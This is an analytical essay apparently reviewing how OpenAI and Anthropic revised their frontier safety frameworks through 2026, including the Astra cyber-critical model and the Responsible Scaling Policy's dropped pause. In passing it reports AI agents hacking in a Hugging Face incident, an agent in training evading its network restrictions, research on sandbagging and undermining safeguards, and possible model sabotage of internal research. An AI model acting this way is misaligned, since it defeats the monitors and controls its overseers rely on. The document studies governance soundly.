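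Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, which would not have met the requirement. But the OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes a seat on the nonprofit's board and the role of "non-voting observer" on the company's. California's memorandum requires a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. Delaware's version only requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and this is the more natural reading of what both documents are meant to achieve.

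Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025 the Not For Private Gain coalition had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano is one of the best-known researchers in the field. His appointment partly meets that request, although the Foundation's announcement does not mention the coalition's report. The Foundation wrote that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment does not address the missing staff or the unpublished rules.

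The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That count is correct, but the appointment does help the committee because two people are now eligible to chair it. Until September, the board could not have replaced Kolter without appointing a new director or removing someone from the company's board.

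The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish "fully public reports at least annually" on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, although a full year has passed since the restructuring. The memorandum also does not require the report to cover the committee, so OpenAI could leave out whether the committee knew about the problems before the Hugging Face incident.

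### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the incident. The state accuses the company of obstructing its investigations and lacking proper safeguards (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

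In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office sues the company and the Foundation, whose board includes the committee. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It has yet to prove these allegations. The state brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a win would not necessarily clarify what the 2025 commitments require.

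The lawsuit does show that the official who receives OpenAI's notices is willing to go to court. Bonta had the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted the state not to object to its restructuring, and he can't use that again. But the memorandum lets him take a breach to the same San Francisco court, whether OpenAI fails to publish its report or cuts the committee's authority without notice. Nobody outside OpenAI had a comparable way to enforce the promise of computing power for Superalignment's research.

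## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a model even if it passes every test in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published a "beta" version of the framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The company announced another rewrite in August 2026, eleven days after reporting that a new model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of danger.

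The 2025 revision loosened more rules than it tightened, though it also fixed some problems. The August 2026 announcement is harder to judge because OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text as of early December.

### The two versions compared

In the 2023 version, OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It graded the model with and without its safeguards, and the grade with safeguards determined what the company could do next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. High capability makes an existing kind of severe harm much more likely, and Critical capability makes an unprecedented kind possible. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

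| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Clarified |
| Release | Only if the grade with safeguards is medium or below | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Better test, looser limit |
| Further development | Only if the grade with safeguards is high or below | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Tightened |
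| Critical level for cyberattacks | Exploits unknown flaws in all software | Exploits them in many well-protected critical systems | Tightened |
| Critical level for biology | Includes helping anyone at all make a known weapon | Only dangerous new agents, or doing the whole job without people | Loosened |
| Critical level for AI research | Does AI research entirely alone | Superhuman researcher, or a lasting fivefold speed-up | Loosened |
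| Persuasion | Tracked | Dropped | Loosened |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons; self-replication | Tracked | Studied, with no thresholds | Loosened |
| Misbehaviour by the model itself | Evidence required at critical | Safeguards required for wide internal use at High in cybersecurity | Tightened |
| Tests during training | At least at every doubling of effective computing power | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them | Loosened |
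| Outside checks of test results | Independent audits | If OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Loosened |
| Safety drills | Recommended yearly | Given low priority | Loosened |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Loosened, with conditions |

Under its 2023 release rule, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities on a model after adding safeguards. Repeating the tests reveals little about safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring users and closing their accounts. A model that refuses test questions can also look safe until somebody finds a way to trick it. OpenAI called the method "flawed" in its 2025 change log. It now writes a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

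OpenAI has not defined "sufficiently minimize", and it gives no figure or level of confidence for the new standard. The earlier grade of medium at least came with a description. In the newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch compared the versions and judged the new one "clearly better but underspecified". It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the safeguard sections generally set no level of assurance.

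### Where the thresholds moved

Under the 2023 text, a model was rated Critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", an almost impossible condition. In 2025 OpenAI reduced this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could reach much sooner. It left unchanged an alternative condition, under which a model is Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

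By contrast, OpenAI raised the biological threshold for Critical. Under the 2023 text, a model was Critical if it gave meaningful help that let anyone create a known biological threat. Under the 2025 text, the same model would be only High, so OpenAI could keep developing it without the extra safeguards that Critical models require. It would still need strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release.

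The 2023 framework rated a model critical for AI research if it could work entirely alone, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version sets the threshold at either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a new generation every four weeks. At that rate, OpenAI would have about three new generations after three months, so waiting for a sustained speed-up would mean discovering late that the threshold had been passed. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and presumably hopes to notice the superhuman agent first.

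Persuasion was the most visible removal. OpenAI argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, that many of the remedies had to come from society, and that its product rules already banned political manipulation. In the newsletter *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this unconvincing and pointed to the old critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. This is a good objection, because such a model could presumably talk an OpenAI employee into switching off a safeguard, and a ban on political campaigning wouldn't prevent that.

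The new rules on misbehaving models are the best part of the revision. OpenAI also began studying models' ability to undermine safeguards and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These are only research categories, but if a High model shows the ability to undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still work.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) justified relying more on automated tests by saying that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This makes a doubling of computing power a worse signal for when to test, but it would be a better reason to add other triggers than to leave the timing to OpenAI's forecasts.

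In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its best models could not yet pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. In June it announced extra precautions because its models were approaching High capability in biology. OpenAI had therefore changed the rules before it saw a result above the threshold, but when it could already guess that one was coming.

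### The Safety Advisory Group and the people above it

OpenAI gave the Safety Advisory Group more duties in 2025 but no power over management. The group approves the company's descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, decides which models the framework covers, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If members disagree, the chair decides.

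All the group's recommendations go to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Under both versions of the framework, management can also decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse management's decision. A drug sponsor can also reject its monitoring committee's advice, but it normally has to receive that advice before deciding.

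Management still appoints the chair and members to renewable one-year terms, but the 2025 text no longer requires management to consult the board. Members of a trial committee normally serve until the trial ends. OpenAI could replace its whole advisory group within a year by letting terms expire, perhaps while a model was in training, and would not have to announce the change or give reasons.

The board also no longer receives some information automatically. Under the 2023 version, it was to receive the appropriate documents without asking, and the advisory group's chair had to share each case with it. The 2025 version gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and a right to demand reports. That right is less useful to part-time directors with no known staff, because they may not know what to ask for.

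OpenAI shortened the rule for revising the framework. The advisory group, management and the board kept their roles, but OpenAI dropped the requirement to submit the evidence for and against a change, probably the most useful part of the old procedure. OpenAI must now review the framework at least once a year, though it need not change anything. Neither version requires public notice of changes or prevents OpenAI from changing a threshold while testing a model against it.

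OpenAI attached a change log to the 2025 version. It lists 12 changes, including the lower priority for safety drills. It leaves out the weaker audit promise, the end of testing at every doubling, the higher biological threshold and the end of board consultation on appointments. OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes" and so didn't claim it was complete, but a reader who relied on it would miss much of the loosening.

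### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

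The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model accomplish less when criminals can use an equally capable model without them. A company that kept expensive restrictions might then lose customers and prevent very little harm. The argument against it is that, if several companies adopted the same clause, each would only have to be slightly more careful than the least careful developer, whose behaviour would then set the standard for everyone.

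This resembles an adaptation planned before a clinical trial begins, which is much better than one improvised after the results. OpenAI wrote the conditions before it needed them, and they are stricter than its ordinary revision rule in that they require a public announcement. The weakness is that OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold.

When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk already created by other companies' models. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally using the clause, and OpenAI might not have to announce the decision. OpenAI did not mention the clause in its August and September 2026 posts about Astra.

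### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, mainly California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It applies to the models subject to those requirements, mostly ones OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

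OpenAI says that its new Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements" and that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. This implies that the new policy is the weaker one, which the two texts only partly support.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
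| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but without thresholds or a settled method |
| Top level for cyberattacks | Halt development until OpenAI specifies strong enough safeguards | No automatic halt |
| Release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Who runs the revision process | Safety Advisory Group recommends, management decides | Legal department oversees |
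| Publishing changes | No requirement | Material changes and reasons within 30 days |

The Governance Framework is weaker than the Preparedness Framework during development. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical capability, but reaching that tier does not automatically stop development. OpenAI can approve further development if it finds the remaining risk acceptable and records why.

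It sets a lower threshold for serious risk than the Preparedness Framework, under which an accident that killed 100 people would fall far short of severe harm. OpenAI must also have a process for reporting serious incidents to the authorities and consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

The rule on revisions is also clearly better. OpenAI must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, then publish them with a justification. It can publish up to 30 days after the change takes effect, so outsiders can object to a change but can't prevent it. The head of Preparedness is among those who may propose revisions, although the person in that post left it two months after the framework's publication.

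The Preparedness Framework therefore has the stronger rule about when to stop, but OpenAI can revise it with less publicity.

### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that one model scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and a different model scored 76% in November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach High capability in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached that level.

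On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

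On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

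Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. The framework's threshold clearly affected the treatment of Astra, but it may have had little to do with the start of the wider pause.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making Astra the first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

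In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It planned to release the model soon, but to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first, and later to extend that access to more people working on defence.

### What should have been ready

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. When it designated Astra as Critical 16 months later, it had not published an update, and its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI broke no firm promise, because it had written only "we expect", but it lacked an update that it had correctly identified as necessary.

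The requirement to halt development was firmer. At Critical capability, OpenAI had to stop until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". The 2025 version lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, so this standard did not exist when the document came out.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed the new controls and continued some of the work that met them. Arguing that Astra was not yet officially Critical on 7 August would be a weak defence, because OpenAI had written in the Governance Framework that, out of caution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

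A better defence is that OpenAI specified the controls on 7 August and the halt applied only until then. In that case, the company satisfied the rule within a day of its finding by publishing a short list. A halt that ends so easily would do little to restrain a company in a hurry. On a stricter reading, OpenAI needed a complete standard first and should have paused everything except safety work. The text is unclear on this, which is a good reason to write the standard before it is needed.

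### Rules written after the result

Most of OpenAI's August changes made work on Astra slower and more expensive. They resemble a trial amendment that protects patients more than a success threshold chosen after the results are known. The new controls on training therefore deserve less suspicion than the decision that Astra was safe enough to release.

That decision depended partly on how often Astra refused to help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra would have passed if OpenAI had written in 2025 that a Critical model must refuse at least 90%. If the requirement had been 95%, the company would have had to improve Astra or lower the requirement in public.

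OpenAI had published no such figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it decided that 91.5% was good enough before or after seeing the score. Refusals are only one layer of protection, and a lower rate might be fine if monitoring catches the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. But under the framework's 2025 version, OpenAI is supposed to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. It may have done this privately for Astra, and publishing the dated thresholds would help its case.

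A late rule can still constrain a decision if the company writes it before seeing the results that the decision depends on. On 6 August OpenAI knew how well Astra could attack computers, but not necessarily how well the finished safeguards would work, so it still had time to set a standard for the safeguards before testing them. It came fairly close to doing this for training, publishing its new isolation and monitoring requirements ten days before it restarted the large run, but it published the test results for release together with its verdict.

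The new standards seem to have had some effect on later models. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models to allow more time to meet the standards. Such a delay would be unlikely if OpenAI had written the standards only to justify what it already wanted to do.

### OpenAI's case for changing the rules

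OpenAI mainly argues that the danger appeared earlier in a model's life than the framework was designed for. The 2025 version focuses on release and generally requires safeguards against severe harm during development only at the Critical level. Yet the main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so following the 2025 text exactly might not have prevented another such accident.

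OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. This added burden is good evidence that the August changes made the rules stricter. Keeping the April 2025 text just for consistency would have been a mistake.

But OpenAI did not need to rewrite the framework to do any of this, because the framework sets minimum requirements and allows the company to do more. OpenAI would need a rewrite to remove a requirement, such as the halt at Critical capability. The case for stricter measures is strong, but it doesn't by itself justify any other changes in the new version.

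### The rewrite by December 2026

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

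The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Although it otherwise only advises, the advisory group also decides whether to disclose a safety incident when staff disagree.

On 20 September an AI agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. That rule covers only the most serious alerts, and this may not have been one. After the incident, OpenAI paused training and testing of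 its most capable models until 1 October.

Since OpenAI has apparently not published the rewritten framework, the April 2025 amendment procedure still applies. In November the company still used the 2025 levels when it rated two GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity. Most of the stricter practices it has adopted since August appear only in blog posts. The amendment procedure covers changes to the framework, so management could apparently relax those practices without asking the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation.

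## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has changed its safety framework more often than OpenAI and has documented the changes much better. It published the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has issued eight new versions since, each with an entry in a public change log. Five of the nine versions took effect between February and July 2026.

In its largest change to the policy, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop training and releasing models that it could not make safe enough with one that depends on what its competitors are doing. It also added some checks that the earlier versions lacked, so the policy has not simply become weaker over time.

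### How the pause worked

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, the first version of the policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the chatbots of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

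Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version that included the pause, sets out the rules most clearly. One of its capability thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon such as a dangerous virus. Whenever Anthropic had a notably more capable model, it had to test whether the model was safely below that threshold. If Anthropic could not show that it was, it had to treat the model as above the threshold.

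A model above the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If that was also impossible, it had to withdraw the model or, where the weights were at risk, delete them. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

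An unclear test result therefore counted against the company. This was probably the policy's best feature, since a developer that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to interpret an unclear result in its own favor.

### Nine versions

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Capability levels, required safeguards and the pause | |
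| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not three; no more tests fixed in advance; new threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Mostly loosened, with some new checks |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds higher thresholds; drops the promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Loosened |
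| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Makes the pause depend on competitors; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause voluntarily | Mostly clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Tightened |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
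| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still the current one.

Some of these changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening the policy. Before version 3.3, a model crossed the higher weapons threshold if it could significantly help an expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The threshold now requires more capability, since the model must be able to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

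### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in the change log.

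Version 2.2 had almost the same rule, but Anthropic had to publish a new version before any change took effect. Since version 3.0, it can publish on the same day the change takes effect. Neither rule sets a minimum notice period, gives outsiders a chance to comment first, or prevents Anthropic from moving a threshold while testing a model against it.

This is still a better procedure than the one for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires no public notice. The main weakness of Anthropic's procedure is that the trust only advises. The two people who propose amendments also give final approval to the company's risk assessments and decide what to do with the models. They will nearly always know the latest model's test results, so they can rarely propose the kind of blind amendment preferred in clinical trials.

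### Four lapses in 2024

When it released version 2.0, Anthropic listed four ways it had failed to follow version 1.0 to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks it used to test a model's autonomy, arguably without making the required policy update. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was still a factor of six in scale away from danger, the safety margin the policy specified.

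Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems right. It also deserves credit for disclosing them voluntarily, since an outsider could hardly have discovered that its private tests were three days late.

Anthropic's response was less reassuring. It said it would track gaps in its testing techniques more systematically, but it dealt with the other three lapses by changing or clarifying the policy. It extended the testing interval to six months, stopped specifying tests in advance and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate future progress. Anthropic listed the need for "more flexibility" in the policy as one of its two lessons from the first year.

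There were real arguments for adding three months to the testing schedule. Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin reliably. But the three-day delay was a weak reason for the change.

### March 2025: no tests for the next level

Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed a model at the level below, so it would have had to write the ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. This closely resembles settling a trial's stopping guidelines before the first interim analysis.

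In the change log for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels. A model might be close to the next threshold in biology but far from it in AI research. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

That is a good argument against grouping the tests by level, but Anthropic could have kept the promise by writing tests for one threshold at a time. It would also have had to keep the promise soon, because seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. By late March it may well have suspected that the model would need them.

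Version 2.1 kept part of the idea. Anthropic described two higher thresholds, one for substantially helping a government's weapons programme and one for dramatically speeding up AI development. It still promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training any model that reached it. It said only that it planned to add more information about the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update, and eleven months later it gave up on defining them.

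### May 2025: a narrower security standard

The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. At first it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exclusion to every employee working for a government and every "sophisticated" insider.

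A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition required no particular skill. The insiders still covered were those without such access, who would find it hardest to steal anything.

The change, which narrowed the ASL-3 standard, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first had to meet that standard. Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards that month (Anthropic, 2026), when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

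Anthropic reasoned that the danger from biological weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It considered a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question) a more likely cause of this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view those employees made little difference to the risk. For the AI research threshold, its main worry was that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

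The argument about numbers is not convincing. A single employee who put the weights online would give everyone an unprotected copy that Anthropic could not take back. A jailbreak may still have been the likelier route, and protecting a company against its own trusted engineers is very difficult. But if Anthropic already met the old standard, it had no obvious need to change it that week, and if it didn't, the amendment let it pass.

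This change most resembles a trial sponsor moving a boundary after seeing the data, out of all those in the log, because the people who approved it could have known how good the company's security was and which model was about to need it. Anthropic called it "a minor revision", but published the change and a reason for it before the model's release, so outsiders could notice the timing.

### February 2026: the pause becomes conditional

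Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy as version 3.0.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the models were dangerous, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

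Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. The company had expected reaching a threshold to help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain finding is a weak argument for action, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

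Anthropic said it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point in its favour, because few outsiders would have noticed a lenient definition, and Anthropic instead changed the pause, which everyone could see.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It promises to delay development or release only in certain situations, all involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold.

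| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay a highly capable model? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model have contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One is close and careless, or too secretive to judge | No |

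The last row most likely describes the industry at the end of 2026, because several companies have models of similar strength and don't tell each other everything. A single secretive competitor is enough to remove the obligation. A model's ability to help make biological weapons doesn't trigger any of these delays either, but Anthropic promises to keep safeguards against that danger at least as strong as ASL-3.

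The earlier pause was also conditional. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and seriously endangered the world. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause on rivals. Under the footnote, Anthropic had to stop unless it found that a rival was dangerous. Under version 3.0, it may continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or safe, so it no longer has to stop when the evidence is poor.

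### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Some people presumably relied on that commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Anyone who joined because of the pause commitment has some reason to feel misled.

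The timing strengthens the complaint. A promise to pause matters only when a company would lose a lot by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the AI research thresholds. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the new version with its reasons. None of the four lapses it admitted in 2024 involved training a model when it should have paused. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause than that it broke it. The distinction matters for judging the company's honesty, but anyone who was relying on the promise has lost that assurance either way.

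The footnote about rivals is a weaker defence than it looks, because Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected to need the exception, before any rival had triggered it.

Anthropic's best argument against pausing alone is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Whether this is right depends mostly on how governments and rivals would respond. If they ignored the pause, it would achieve little beyond removing one of the more careful companies from the race. But it might do a great deal of good if it alarmed governments into acting or embarrassed a rival into pausing too.

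The evidence doesn't settle whether pausing development would produce more agreement about the danger. Anthropic's thresholds had not produced much, but in those cases the company announced an uncertain finding and kept selling the model. A leading developer that stopped work and gave up the revenue would be much harder to ignore, though a company would understandably not want to test this itself.

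Two of the three reasons for version 3.0 also don't justify dropping the pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic was already supposed to assume the worst when test results were ambiguous. And a pause is meant for exactly the situation in which adequate safeguards are impossible. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping it, and that argument will persuade people who think Anthropic's rivals are reckless much more than people who think Anthropic overestimates its own importance.

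### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of better AI while approaching that threshold. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner.

In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models, counting improvements in methods as well as chips, had grown about 35-fold a year. A model crossed the higher AI research threshold if two years' worth of this growth happened in one, an increase of 35², or roughly a thousandfold. In version 3.0, Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.1, it specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

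By version 3.4, the definition had two alternative tests. The first required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had seen over a long period without such help. AI also had to be plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend had to seem likely to accelerate further. This test excluded cases where AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant. The second test was whether a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

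Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is plausible, and the new exclusion makes sense because there is less reason to fear a runaway acceleration if AI only keeps progress steady. However, the new definition took effect in version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and the company's next Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week later.

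The measurement was also very close to a factor of two. Zinner (2026) compared the relevant documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-written with a bot. In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold improvement in a year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement, while a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold.

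METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

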